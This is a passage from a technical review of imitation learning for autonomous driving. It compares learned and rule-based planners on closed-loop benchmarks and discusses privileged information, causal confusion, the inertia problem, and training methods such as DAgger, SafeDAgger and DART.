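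Random simulation finds such cases far less efficiently. Bak and Tran ran 150 million random encounters at equal altitude and found about one collision per 88,000 encounters. When the altitude difference also changed during the encounter, the rate fell to about one in 21 million. In most of the equal-altitude collisions, the aircraft controlled by the networks was slow and the intruder was fast. The controlled aircraft flew no faster than 138 m/s in any of them, while the backward search found a collision in which it flew at 269 m/s.

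For aircraft flying at 305 to 366 m/s, the search also checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. This proves safety only for the rounded system. The search also checks the aircraft's positions only once a second, so two aircraft flying towards each other at these speeds can cross the entire unsafe zone between two checks.

The method works only if the network has few inputs, so it can't be applied to a network that drives from camera images. A copy of IPG Driver, with four inputs, would be small enough. But the search would have to allow for every way the lead car might brake, which creates many more possible pasts than an intruder that flies straight does.

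### Rules and learned planners in dangerous traffic

The large driving benchmarks of 2026 mostly test networks that learned from human drivers. They compare learned driving with rule-based driving in general, and are less useful for judging how well a network can copy a particular rule. The networks tested are usually planners, which output a short path for a separate controller to follow.

One of the newest benchmarks is NavSafe-∞, which Bao and colleagues published in September 2026. It has 280 dangerous scenarios in 28 categories, built from real driving recordings and run as photorealistic closed-loop simulations. According to *LaWanle*, the best of 20 learned policies succeeds in 62% of cases and a rule-based planner in 81%. Over 280 scenarios, that is a difference of about 53, which is too large to be due to chance.

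Many learned planners do much worse than the best one. *AutoAgent0* (2026) ran eight unaided on the same scenarios, and their success rates ranged from 21% to 51%. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) reports 29.4% for another planner, trained by imitation.

The rule-based planner's 81% may reflect its inputs as well as its rules, but *LaWanle* doesn't name the planner or say what inputs it received. In other benchmarks, such planners often read exact positions from the simulator. In the NAVSIM results in *DriveZero* (2026), for example, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed has the true positions of everything around it, while most of its competitors have only cameras. If the same is true in NavSafe-∞, part of the 19-point lead comes from better information, and a network copying that planner from camera images would not have that advantage.

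Learned planners have overtaken PDM-Closed on NAVSIM, which scores a single four-second plan for each recorded scene. PDM-Closed scores 89.1 out of 100, compared with 94.8 for human drivers. DriveRL, a network trained by reinforcement learning that, like PDM-Closed, reads exact positions, scores 95.8. Some camera-based planners also beat PDM-Closed, including DrivoR, which scores 93.7 but succeeded in only 51% of the NavSafe-∞ scenarios. *LaWanle* similarly found that planners with high NAVSIM scores failed many ordinary turns in closed loop.

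PDM-Closed first became known through nuPlan, an older closed-loop benchmark, where it outscored the existing learned planners in 2023. It simulates several candidate paths, with speeds from a car-following formula, and picks the one that scores best for safety and progress. Every planner in nuPlan receives the positions of surrounding objects instead of images, so the comparison was fairer than one between a rule-based planner given exact positions and a network given camera images.

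The original nuPlan result is now mainly of historical interest because DriveRL showed that a network with exact inputs can beat PDM-Closed on at least one benchmark. Researchers have also added harder tests to nuPlan. *G2DP* (2026) uses nuPlan's standard set of about 1,100 scenarios and 335 hand-made ones designed to be difficult.

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) tests collision avoidance more directly. It uses 14 recorded city drives and inserts a vehicle that the car would hit after about four seconds if it carried on unchanged. The vehicle is standing in the lane, coming head-on or crossing from the side. In the head-on case, braking only softens the impact, so the car has to steer to avoid a collision. A neural renderer produces new camera images as the car moves, and each scenario runs 100 times with small variations.

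*LaWanle* reports that the two learned planners in the original study, UniAD and VAD, collided in 89% and 93% of runs. Both had learned from recordings without any collisions. Ljungbergh and colleagues found that both perceived the scene accurately, so poor perception can't be the main explanation of the collisions.

Newer planners collide less often. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), SparseDrive collided in 28.0% of NeuroNCAP runs and DiffusionDrive in 37.5%. Further training on artificially generated dangerous scenes cut these rates to 12.2% and 19.2%. This supports the view that many of the failures came from situations missing from the training data.

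Fail2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, provides evidence on networks that did copy a rule. It pairs ordinary routes with altered versions that contain unusual events, so the difference in a network's results between the two shows how much it depends on familiar situations. *AutoAgent0* reports that TF++, the improved TransFuser from *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, succeeded on 78.5% of the ordinary routes and 61.1% of the altered ones.

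TFv6, a newer network from the same family, succeeded on 93.3% of ordinary routes and 70.7% of altered ones. This was an improvement over the earlier version of about 15 points on ordinary routes but only about 10 on altered ones. There are no results for the rule-based experts, which may also fail on some of the altered routes.

### What each kind of test can show

Tests on recorded scenes are easy to run on many thousands of situations, and they can reveal that a network doesn't react to a hazard at all. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) edits hazards into recorded camera images and checks whether the planned path responds safely. The best of seven planners responded safely in 21% of cases, and DrivoR, despite its high NAVSIM score, in only 5%. The planner whose path changed most was not the safest, so a changed path alone doesn't show that a network has recognized the hazard.

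Passing a test on recorded driving is much weaker evidence of safety than passing a closed-loop test. *Driving on Memory* (2026) presents a planner that relies on stored information and has no cameras or other sensors to see the road. It scored 87.1 in an open-loop test but only 28.1 in closed-loop safety tests with inserted road users. A planner cannot avoid a car it cannot detect, but the open-loop score barely reflects this limitation.

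Open-loop replay can rank training methods misleadingly even when the recording includes attacking vehicles. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* tested its planners both on such a replay and in closed loop. On the replay, DiffusionDrive did better after training on simple rule-based danger scenes than after training on the paper's own scenes. In closed loop, its collision rate was 34.3% after training on the rule-based scenes and 19.2% after training on the paper's own.

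Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *BridgeSim* that the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores drops sharply once the simulation runs longer than the planned path. A model that plans four seconds ahead therefore needs tests that last considerably longer than that.

Averages can hide the failures that matter most, as they do in the action loss. DiffusionDrive has an average NAVSIM score of 88.1, but Sural and Rajkumar (2026), in *DriveSafer*, found that it scored zero in 653 of 12,146 scenes, or about one in nineteen. A zero means that the planned path led to a collision, left the drivable area or went the wrong way.

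Random closed-loop driving is the only one of these methods that can estimate how often a copy will crash, provided the simulated traffic resembles real traffic. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one emergency in 1,000 ends in a crash, a copy has to get through about 3,000 emergencies without crashing. At one emergency per hour, as in the IPG Driver test, that takes about 3,000 hours of driving. Engineers can shorten the test by making emergencies more frequent, but they then need a separate estimate of how often each kind occurs on real roads.

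Adversarial testing instead checks whether a crash is possible within stated limits. A single collision proves that it is, and engineers can use the recording to see what to fix. A search that finds no collision doesn't prove that a crash is impossible. The adversarial lead cars each tended to converge on one tactic, so another training run could find a crash that all the earlier runs had missed.

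Only an exhaustive check can rule out crashes, and only within the model of the world it uses. For a copied car-following rule, that model would have to set limits on the lead car's braking, road friction and sensor delay. If it limited the lead car's braking to 2 m/s², the check would not cover the emergencies in which the small copy of IPG Driver crashed.

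## What the rule sees and the network does not

The copies of IPG Driver read exact distances and speeds from the simulator, as the rule did. A network that drives from cameras, radar or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) has less information than the rule that produces its training data. Privileged information is anything the rule can read from the simulator that the network must infer from its sensors or can't know at all. Examples are the exact speed of the car ahead, another car's pedal position, and a pedestrian standing behind a parked van.

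Researchers accept this mismatch because it makes good teachers easy to obtain. Chen and colleagues used two-stage training, in which a privileged driver teaches a network that has only sensors. This method is often called learning by cheating and has become the usual way to train driving networks in simulation. Tampuu and colleagues point out that a program can also run the teacher on the same frame once for each navigation command (left, right, straight on), so that every frame has a training label for every command.

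### One image, two labels

Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s towards a van parked 20 m ahead. In one recording, a pedestrian hidden behind the van is about to walk into the road. The rule reads the pedestrian's position and speed, predicts a collision and brakes at 3 m/s². In another recording, the camera image is the same but nobody is behind the van, so the rule holds the car's speed.

No network can fit both labels from that image. If one such frame in twenty has a hidden pedestrian, the output with the lowest squared error is the average label, −0.15 m/s², which leaves a mean squared error of 0.43 however large the network is.

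When the pedestrian steps out 8 m ahead, the car driven by the network is still travelling at 9.8 m/s. It could stop by braking at about 6 m/s², which is possible on a dry road. But the rule had always slowed the car to 5.3 m/s by this point, so the recordings also contain no example of a car travelling at nearly full speed with a pedestrian visible 8 m ahead.

Zimmerlin and colleagues describe a failure of this kind at night in the CARLA simulator. The network's car hit a pedestrian only a few frames after the headlights lit them up. The expert would have braked earlier, before the pedestrian was visible on camera, and the researchers think this is why the network had not learned to brake so late.

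### CARLA and its rule-based expert

CARLA is an open-source 3D simulator with towns, traffic, pedestrians and weather. It produces simulated camera images and lidar scans, and it also gives programs direct access to the true state of the world. In the usual setup described in *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), a privileged driver, often a hand-written program, reads the traffic lights and the true motion of every road user. Recordings of its driving are then used to train a network that receives only sensor data.

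The most widely used of these experts is PDM-Lite. It can handle all 38 types of scenario in CARLA's current test suite, such as a building site that blocks the lane while traffic approaches in the other one. *DriveLM* (2023) explains its six stages:

1. A search over the exact road map turns a list of route points, up to 200 m apart, into a dense path. Where a scenario will block the lane, the program shifts part of the path into the next lane.
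2. For each moving road user within 50 m, it predicts the next two seconds in steps of a twentieth of a second, assuming unchanged steering and pedals.
3. The intelligent driver model computes a safe speed for every vehicle, pedestrian, stop sign and traffic light that isn't green on the path ahead. PDM-Lite takes the lowest of these speeds.
4. It simulates its own car for two seconds at that speed.
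5. If the car's outline would overlap another vehicle's, it sets the target speed to zero. It ignores overlaps with the vehicle it is following and with vehicles running into it from behind.
6. Simple controllers convert the path and target speed into steering, throttle and brake.

The first stage depends on knowing which scenario is coming, and the second depends on the controls of other vehicles, which a camera can't measure. *CaRL* (2025) notes that no existing perception system predicts the scenario information that PDM-Lite reads, so better cameras alone would not give the network all the information the rule uses.

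PDM-Lite completes 92.3% of the routes in Bench2Drive without an infraction. This benchmark has 220 routes of about 150 m, each with one dangerous situation. On the 36 routes of Longest6 v2, each roughly 2 km long, its driving score is 73 out of 100. It loses points there for driving too slowly, at an average of 12.5 km/h according to *CaRL*, so a network that copies it could score above 73.

A small change in how the expert drives can affect the network trained on it more than the expert itself. By default, PDM-Lite slows down gently for pedestrians still hidden behind parked cars. Zimmerlin and colleagues made it brake later and harder, so that it stopped about 4 m from the pedestrian, who was by then in plain view. Networks trained on the new recordings hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, while the expert's own pedestrian collision rate did not change. The survey *Planning-Oriented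 End-to-End Autonomous Driving* therefore distinguishes how well an expert drives from how easily a network can learn to drive like it.

### Making the expert easier to copy

*LEAD*, from December 2025, tested this idea on a larger scale. It identifies three mismatches between PDM-Lite and its copies: visibility, uncertainty and intent. PDM-Lite reacts to road users that the network's sensors can't detect. It also has exact speeds and accelerations, so it can safely use gaps that would be too tight for a driver who has to estimate them. Finally, it follows a dense path, while the network receives a single route point that may be far away.

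The researchers made the expert ignore road users that wouldn't be visible in the network's camera view, given their size, the weather and the time of day. The expert now stops only for traffic lights inside the camera image. The network doesn't receive the speed limit, and signs appear in its camera image only occasionally, so the expert also keeps to the typical speed of nearby traffic when that is lower than the limit.

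The rule-based controller was made more cautious to account for uncertainty. It brakes for visible hazards nearby even when it predicts no collision, and it drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain. When turning across oncoming traffic, it treats the approaching vehicles as larger than they are.

The researchers then recorded the same amount of driving in the same places and retrained TransFuser++, the improved TransFuser, without changing its design. Its driving score on Longest6 v2, averaged over three trained networks, rose from 22.5 to 34.1, while the expert scored 73 both before and after it was modified. On Bench2Drive the network gained only 1.4 points. The modified expert completed 96.6% of Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, up from 92.3%, so slightly cleaner demonstrations may explain a little of the improvement.

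Two changes to the network dealt with intent. TransFuser++ took in the route point at a late stage, through a small recurrent layer that refined the planned path. The new version, TFv6, has no such layer and processes the point together with the sensor data. It also receives three route points (the previous, current and next) instead of one. The table gives the driving scores as the changes accumulate:

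| Version | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++, PDM-Lite recordings | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Same network, modified expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Recurrent layer removed | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three route points | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| More data, more sensors, larger network | 62 | 95.2 |

The last row combines a wide camera view, lidar and radar with 73 hours of driving instead of 40. Better sensors narrow the mismatch by letting the network detect more of what the rule sees. In a smaller version of TFv6 with cameras all round, adding either lidar or radar raised the Longest6 v2 score from 43 to 52.

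The best TFv6 completed 86.8% of Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, still about ten percentage points below its expert, although their driving scores differ by less than two points. An infraction near the end of a short route lowers the driving score only slightly but still counts as a failure. On routes of about 12 km in Town13, a CARLA town missing from the training data, TFv6 scored 4.0 on a distance-adjusted driving score, while PDM-Lite scored 58.5. *LEAD* attributes most of the remaining gap to the expert to limits of behaviour cloning such as compounding errors.

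In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) trained a network to copy PDM-Lite using the true positions of surrounding objects instead of sensor data. It scored 74.7 on Longest6 v2, slightly above its expert, so the shortfall of sensor-based copies on these fairly simple routes probably comes mostly from having to infer the scene. This is an estimate at best, because the networks' designs and training sets also differ. On the Town13 routes, the same network scored 28.6 against the expert's 61.6, even though its training data included that town.

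Some of the remaining errors occur because the expert, PDM-Lite, passes very close to obstacles. The network trained to copy it sometimes scraped them, usually because it returned to its lane too early. Gerstenecker and colleagues suggest that the expert should leave more room, although it would then drive around obstacles more slowly.

### When extra information makes the copy worse

Giving the network more inputs doesn't always help. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a camera image that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the car brakes. Braking lasts for many frames, so the light is nearly always on in the recordings while the expert brakes. A network can reach a low loss by braking whenever the light is on. In use, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so a network that relies on the light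 never starts braking. A network trained with the dashboard covered has to respond to what is on the road instead, such as a pedestrian.

Causal confusion is a network's reliance on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. Braking and the brake light are correlated because the pedestrian who made the expert brake a moment ago is usually still there, so the expert keeps braking, and the earlier braking has already switched on the light. This correlation holds as long as the expert drives, so it appears in held-out recordings as well as in the training data. Once the network drives, its own previous action controls the light, and the light no longer carries any information about the pedestrian.

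The last action can mislead a network in the same way. In the car-following example, the rule's command was −1.50 m/s² and, a tenth of a second later, −1.42. A network that repeated the previous command would be off by 0.08, a squared error of 0.0064. If it controlled the car, it would repeat its first command forever, whatever the lead car did. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. It can occur even when the last action isn't an input, because the network can often infer that action from a few past frames.

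De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the network's inputs in tests on simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, the network with this extra input predicted held-out actions better but played worse. They also reprint results from a driving experiment in the game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent path made better predictions on recordings than one without it, but it needed more human interventions (2.94 compared with 1.30) and had more collisions (6.49 compared with 3.38). The collision counts varied widely between runs, so the intervention counts are firmer evidence.

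One remedy is to train a single network that works with any subset of its inputs, by hiding inputs at random during training, and then to search for the subset the expert uses. The search either compares how well the network drives with each subset or asks the expert for its action in selected states. When the expert is a hand-written rule, engineers can read its inputs in the formula. A program can also switch on the brake light in a saved state, run the rule again and find that the command is the same. This helps less with camera images, where the brake light is a patch of pixels and not a separate variable.

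Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, find misleading inputs by choosing the system's starting states, without asking the expert. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never removes an input the expert depends on, but they demonstrated it only on balancing a pole and moving a simple arm.

### The car that stops and never restarts

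Some suspicious inputs can't be left out because they are necessary. A driver can't decide how hard to brake without knowing the car's speed, so Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, gave their network the speed along with the camera image. The network developed what they call the inertia problem, in which the car stopped, for instance at a red light, and then had difficulty setting off again.

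A network can learn never to accelerate from a standstill because the recordings contain far more frames of the expert waiting than of the expert starting to move. Suppose the expert waits 30 seconds at a light and the recording has ten frames per second. The expert is stationary and doesn't accelerate in about 300 frames, and presses the accelerator while still stationary in only one. A network that never accelerates from a standstill is wrong in only that one frame, without recognising a green light, but when it drives, it stays stopped until the test ends.

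Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, so its image-processing part had to detect visual signs of how fast a car should be moving, such as free road or the colour of a light. This reduces the network's dependence on the speed input but does not remove it. Later, *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) added a separate first stage that learns whether the car should stop or go. Its network stalled far less often, but it still stalled in a few cases, including at traffic lights. Stalling was mainly a problem on empty roads, because in traffic the movement of other vehicles could trigger the network to start the car.

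### Shortcuts in copies of PDM-Lite

Newer networks still use these shortcuts. Gerstenecker and colleagues looked for them by changing one thing at a time in their network's exact inputs, which is hard to do with camera images. They placed the car behind a building site, with oncoming traffic that made overtaking unsafe, and rotated the car on the spot. Once the car was turned 10 to 15 degrees, the network's planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, although the other lane was still occupied.

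PDM-Lite turns out of its lane only once the road is clear, so in its recordings a turned car nearly always means a clear road. The network learned to rely on the car's angle instead of the traffic. The training data already included artificially shifted and rotated positions, which weakened the effect but did not remove it at large angles.

The same network reacted to the traffic cones at a building site, not to the obstacle. When the researchers deleted the cones and left the warning sign in the lane, the network planned a path straight into the sign. When they moved the whole site to the opposite lane, the network still swerved. CARLA's building sites all look alike, so the network could fit the training data without learning where the obstacle was.

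The researchers left the car's own speed out of the network's inputs because in early tests it caused more confusion than benefit. Removing a misleading input can shift a network's reliance to another one, and this network seems to have used the speed limit as a substitute. With a higher limit, it planned to stop closer to a crossing pedestrian, as if the car were travelling faster and needed more distance. A car already moving slowly might therefore stop braking, or even accelerate, to match the familiar pattern.

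### Steering towards the next route point

A network can also use route points as a shortcut. In the recordings, the expert's path almost always leads to the next point, so a network can do well by steering towards it. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* described this behaviour in 2023. It can help by bringing a car that has drifted off its route back to it. But *LEAD* found that TransFuser++ steered sharply towards a point in the neighbouring lane regardless of traffic, and behaved similarly when the point lay inside an obstacle.

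The late recurrent layer made this worse. Its 64 units were too few to weigh the point properly against the scene. The layer also affected steering but not speed, so a car that had left its route could turn hard towards the point at a speed suited to following the lane. Removing the layer made the network less sensitive to the exact position of the point, but the car strayed from its route more often because it no longer returned quickly after an error.

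The evidence for giving the network more route points is mixed. When Zimmerlin and colleagues gave TransFuser++ two points instead of one, its driving score fell from 85 to 82. With three points and no recurrent layer, TFv6's score rose by 2.0 on Bench2Drive, but its gain of 1.4 on Longest6 v2 is smaller than the variation between trained networks. *LEAD* argues that extra points help only if the network can combine them with the scene early enough. That would explain both results, but nobody has tested the two changes in every combination.

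*LaWanle* shows that training can make a network more dependent on the route it is given. The study took a lane-keeping network that had been taught to make turns and trained it further on recovery data, which recorded the car returning to its line after being pushed off it. Shifting the supplied route sideways by 1.75 m then moved the network's planned path by 38% of that distance, twice as far as in a network trained equally long without the recovery data. In Odyssey, one of the test simulators, the supplied route lies metres off the lane at corners. Of 12 turns the network had driven cleanly there before the extra training, it managed 2 afterwards with the supplied route and 11 with an accurate one.

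The researchers then shifted the route at random during training to make it an unreliable guide. The network's dependence on the route fell back to 18%, and it passed 6 of the 12 turns with the inaccurate route. But it didn't pass more turns overall than a network trained equally long on the old data. The labels in this study lead back to a human driver's line, so the result concerns route inputs in general, not copies of a rule.

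### Why more of the same recordings do not help

More recordings usually reduce the small mistakes that start compounding error, but they don't reduce the errors caused by missing information or shortcuts. In the van example, the squared error stays at 0.43 whether there are a thousand frames or a million. Another hundred hours of recordings at traffic lights would contain the same 300 to 1 ratio of waiting to setting off. Codevilla and colleagues found that their networks stopped improving beyond a certain amount of data, and even got worse in unfamiliar surroundings. They attribute this to recordings growing in volume faster than in variety.

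One failure can still lead to another in a single drive. A shortcut is harmless until the network's own actions break the correlation it relies on, and a missed pedestrian or a false start can put the car in states that the recordings don't cover.

Correcting a shortcut requires recordings in which the misleading signal would lead to the wrong action, such as a stationary car that should move off because the light is green and the road is empty. DAgger, in which the expert labels states that the network has reached, produces such frames whenever the network stalls. But DAgger can't supply information that the sensors lack. If the expert still brakes for the pedestrian hidden behind the van, its corrections, like the original recordings, pair the same sensor input with different actions.

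Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, limited the correcting expert to road users in the network's field of view. They also discarded the frames leading up to a collision if the other vehicle was out of sight, and kept only the recovery afterwards. The restricted expert drives worse than PDM-Lite, scoring 55 on Longest6 v2 against PDM-Lite's 73, but its corrections produced a better network. Before any corrections, the camera-based network SimLingo completed 67.3% of Bench2Drive routes without an infraction. This rose to 73.5% with the restricted expert's corrections and stayed about the same, at 66.7%, with PDM-Lite's.

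That comparison overstates the effect of the field of view, because the PDM-Lite version also lacked a new rule for when the expert takes over and had fewer evasive manoeuvres to choose from. When Zhong and colleagues removed only the field-of-view limit, success fell from 73.5% to 69.9%, a difference of about eight routes out of 220. Removing either of the other two changes lowered success by about as much.

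## Training on the states the network reaches

DAgger gathers training data while the network drives, and labels every state with the action the expert would have taken there. Ross and colleagues introduced it in 2011, in the same paper as the linear error bound. It works in rounds:

1. The expert drives, and a program trains the first network on the recorded states and actions.
2. The network drives. In each state it reaches, the program computes the expert's action and saves it as the label, while the car carries out the network's action.
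3. The program adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains the next network on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the engineers keep whichever network does best in validation.

Suppose the network copying the car-following rule has let the gap shrink to 15 m at 20 m/s, behind a lead car at the same speed. The rule would have kept a gap of 35 m, so the recordings of it driving contain no similar states. For this state, the rule's formula gives an acceleration of 0.1 × (15 − 5 − 30) = −2 m/s², and the next network trains on the state with that acceleration as its label.

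The first networks may drive so badly that they mostly reach states no later network will reach. To limit this, the expert can make a random share of the decisions in step 2, with the share shrinking each round. Ross and colleagues report that leaving the network in full control after the first round often works best in practice.

One test of DAgger used a planning algorithm as the expert in the video game Super Mario Bros. The planner read the game's internal state, while the learner received only features of the screen image. Under plain behaviour cloning, Mario often got stuck against an obstacle, because the planner always jumped well before reaching one. Training on more of the planner's recordings didn't help. DAgger's later rounds added those stuck positions to the training data, along with the planner's way out of them, and Mario then covered about 3,000 of the 4,200 to 4,300 units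 in a stage. In a kart-racing game with a human expert, the DAgger network stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. The cloned network fell off about as often however many laps it trained on.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee rests on a short argument. Let ε_N be the lowest average error that any single network could reach on the data from all N rounds. The training method must have "no regret", which means that the average error of the networks it produces, each tested on the states from its own round, approaches ε_N as the rounds go on. At least one of those networks is no worse than the average, and its error comes from states it reached itself. It therefore meets the condition of the linear bound, and its extra cost over a drive is at most

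c × T × ε_N + a constant

where c is again the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

As with the linear bound, this bound is only useful if c is small, so the expert has to be able to recover from the network's mistakes. The error ε_N must also be small, so the network has to be able to fit the expert in all the states collected, which is impossible if the expert brakes for pedestrians the cameras can't see.

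Two further conditions rarely hold in driving research. The theorem assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point that training can find, and a deep network's loss doesn't have this shape. The version for a finite amount of data also needs on the order of c²T² rounds. For a 15-second drive with T = 150 decisions and c = 1, that is about 22,500 rounds, ignoring constants. Ross and colleagues suggest that a finer analysis might reduce this to order T, and they used 20 rounds in their own experiments. The theorem gives a good reason to train on the network's own states, but it doesn't guarantee the performance of a network trained for only a few rounds.

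### Labels that come too late

When the expert is a hand-written rule, a program can compute the 36,000 labels for an hour of driving within seconds. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that people are bad at providing these labels because they have to steer a car that doesn't respond to their steering. They also get tired. Wu and colleagues could have used DAgger in their intersection study with little extra work, because in the blended runs the simulator was already computing the rule's acceleration in states that the network had helped to reach.

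A formula gives a training label in every state, even when that label isn't useful. Suppose the copy is travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m behind a stationary car. The car-following rule commands its hardest braking, −3 m/s². Stopping takes 67 m at that rate, so the copy hits the car at 12.6 m/s. This is the best action available to the rule, but braking had to begin at least 27 m earlier to avoid the collision. If the next lane is free, the right action is to steer into it, but the rule can't provide that label because it controls only the pedals.

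After a collision, both cars stand still with a gap of zero, a state the formula was not designed for. The formula commands −0.5 m/s² for as long as the other car stays there, so each minute would add 600 identical examples of braking while stationary. Ross and colleagues suspected a similar problem in the Mario data, where early networks produced many frames of Mario stuck in one place. Letting the planner make some of the decisions gave slightly better results, perhaps because it got Mario moving again.

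Zhong and colleagues measured how often PDM-Lite's labels come too late to prevent a crash. They let a network drive until it crashed, went back to the states before the crash, and simulated PDM-Lite's plan from each one. About 30% of these plans still ended in a collision. When PDM-Lite brakes for a predicted collision, it doesn't check whether braking will avoid it.

This version of the expert also tries paths shifted sideways, away from the other road user's direction of travel. Inside junctions, where stopping may leave the car in the way, it tries a quarter and a half of the current speed as well as a full stop. It keeps only plans that stay in a permitted lane and avoid the collision in a short simulation.

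They then collected data in two separate runs. In one, the network drove until it crashed or broke a rule, and they kept the states before the failure, with corrected labels, and the expert's recovery afterwards. In the other, the expert took over once ordinary emergency braking could no longer prevent the collision, and they kept only the expert's driving from then on. The runs had to be separate because an early takeover prevents the failures recorded in the first.

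With these changes and the restricted field of view, SimLingo's driving score on Longest6 v2 rose from 22 to 44, and its success rate on the unusual events of Fail2Drive rose from 55% to 66%. Corrections from the standard PDM-Lite had not helped SimLingo on Bench2Drive, so DAgger with a rule-based expert may achieve nothing if the expert's labels are poor.

An older method, *ADAPS* (Li, Wolinski and Lin, 2019), replays each simulated crash and starts a collision-avoidance algorithm from every recorded state before it. This identifies the last state from which the algorithm can still avoid the crash. The method also finds the first state in which the algorithm detects the danger, and takes avoidance examples only from the states between these two.

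They tested this on a car with one obstacle in its lane, placed at 50 different positions. Before training on a crash, their system hit the obstacle every time. After they analysed one crash on a straight road, it avoided the obstacle in all 50 runs there but in none on a curved road. It avoided obstacles on the curved road only after they analysed a crash there too. Their system had separate networks for detecting danger, following the lane and avoiding obstacles. A single network trained on the crash data failed in all 50 runs on both roads, so choosing the training states well was not enough by itself.

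*Lao Siji* (2026), which trains the network of the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot in closed loop, uses a simpler filter that keeps only the states before the first infraction. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) gives the general reason for such filters: some of the states a network reaches are harder to recover from than others, and some yield noisy corrections.

### SafeDAgger, an early test with a rule-based expert

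Zhang and Cho were among the first to apply DAgger to driving with a hand-written rule as the expert. They used TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with road markings added to make the tracks look like motorways. The rule used the car's position, heading and speed and its distances to other cars. It kept the car in its lane at up to the speed limit, changed lanes to pass a slower car if there was room, and otherwise braked. The learner received only a small camera image and output a steering angle between −1 and +1 and a yes-or-no braking decision.

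SafeDAgger adds a second network that uses the first network's internal image features to predict whether its steering angle will differ from the rule's by more than 0.05 (a squared difference of 0.0025). That is 2.5% of the range from full left to full right. The threshold was chosen to flag about a fifth of the original training frames.

During data collection, the learner drives until the second network predicts that the learner's action will differ from the rule's. The rule then drives until this warning ends, and only the frames with a warning go into the training set. The car therefore rarely gets into serious trouble, and most of the new data come from situations where the learner is just starting to make mistakes.

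Zhang and Cho ran three rounds of SafeDAgger, which added 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 examples. For comparison, they trained another network with ordinary DAgger, using the same number of new examples each round, drawn at random from up to 390,000 frames. They tested the networks for up to three laps on each of three unfamiliar tracks, with and without traffic. The SafeDAgger network improved much faster, and after the third round it drove perfectly without help. Because both networks had the same number of new labels, the difference must come from which frames they trained on.

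The second network was also useful during the tests. When it could hand control to the rule, the purely cloned network drove perfectly even before any extra round. At that stage the rule drove 7.11% of the time without traffic and 10.81% with traffic, and these shares fell in later rounds.

This is encouraging but limited evidence about collision avoidance. The disagreement measure ignores the brake, so a learner that steered correctly but drove towards a slower car without braking would count as safe. The tests covered only three tracks. In a simulator, the second network isn't needed to choose training frames, because a program can run the rule in every frame and compare its action exactly with the learner's. The second network makes more sense in a real car, where exact positions may be unavailable and a person would have to take over. For that case, Zhang and Cho trained a version that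 predicts disagreement a second ahead, with similar results.

### Disturbing the expert instead

DAgger puts a partly trained network in control, which is harmless in a simulator but dangerous on a road. Adding noise to the expert's actions, as described earlier, produces off-course states while keeping the expert in control. The noise has to be about the right size, and *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) gives a method for choosing it.

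The engineers make the noise resemble the network's own errors. They first train a network on some recordings and measure how far its actions differ from the expert's on recordings it hasn't trained on. If a car-following copy has a typical error of 0.2 m/s², they add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s² during the next recordings. With several controls, the noise also reproduces the correlations between their errors, for instance if the network tends to brake too late and steer too far at the same time. The engineers can scale the noise up if they expect larger errors in closed loop.

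The researchers compared the methods on four simulated walking and running robots, with another neural network as the expert. DART matched DAgger on all four. During data collection on the most complex robot, a humanoid with 17 controls, DART's noise lowered the expert's score by only 5%, while DAgger's networks scored over 80% below the expert. DART needed a third of the computing time, because DAgger retrained its network after every demonstration. Noise of a fixed size that was the same in every direction did poorly.

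In a second test, four people taught a real robot to clear a path to a bottle in a cluttered cupboard. Success rose from 49% with plain cloning to 79% with DART. With twice as much noise, it was 72%, perhaps because the disturbances made the robot harder for people to control, a problem a hand-written rule wouldn't have.

Laskey and colleagues did not test driving. When a rule is copied in a simulator, their method has no safety advantage over DAgger, because simulated crashes do no harm. Its only remaining advantage is that it takes less computing time. Noise on this scale also would not have taught the IPG Driver copy to respond to a lead car braking at 6 m/s².

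### Wider demonstrations

Engineers can also vary the situations in which the expert drives without changing the training method. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* describes a project that moved from casual recordings to planned ones. Its first network, trained on about seven minutes of manual driving, could follow the road in one town, but about one run in ten ended in a collision.

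For the final version, a program went through every starting point on the maps of two towns and worked out which turns were possible at the next junction. It placed the car at the starting point, shifted up to 25 cm to one side and turned by up to 3 degrees, and let CARLA's autopilot drive for 30 seconds. The autopilot chooses its turns at random, so the program then checked which turn the car had made and kept the recording only if that turn was possible at the junction and still under-represented at that starting point. This produced 448 recordings, or about 3.3 hours, which the study cut into 236,882 overlapping windows of five frames.

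The network trained on these recordings drove for hours on familiar and unfamiliar routes without a collision or human help, and it also drove in a town it had never seen. It sometimes returned to the road after leaving it completely. The training set contained no recovery recordings or DAgger data, so the small offsets at the start were the only examples of a car away from its usual course.

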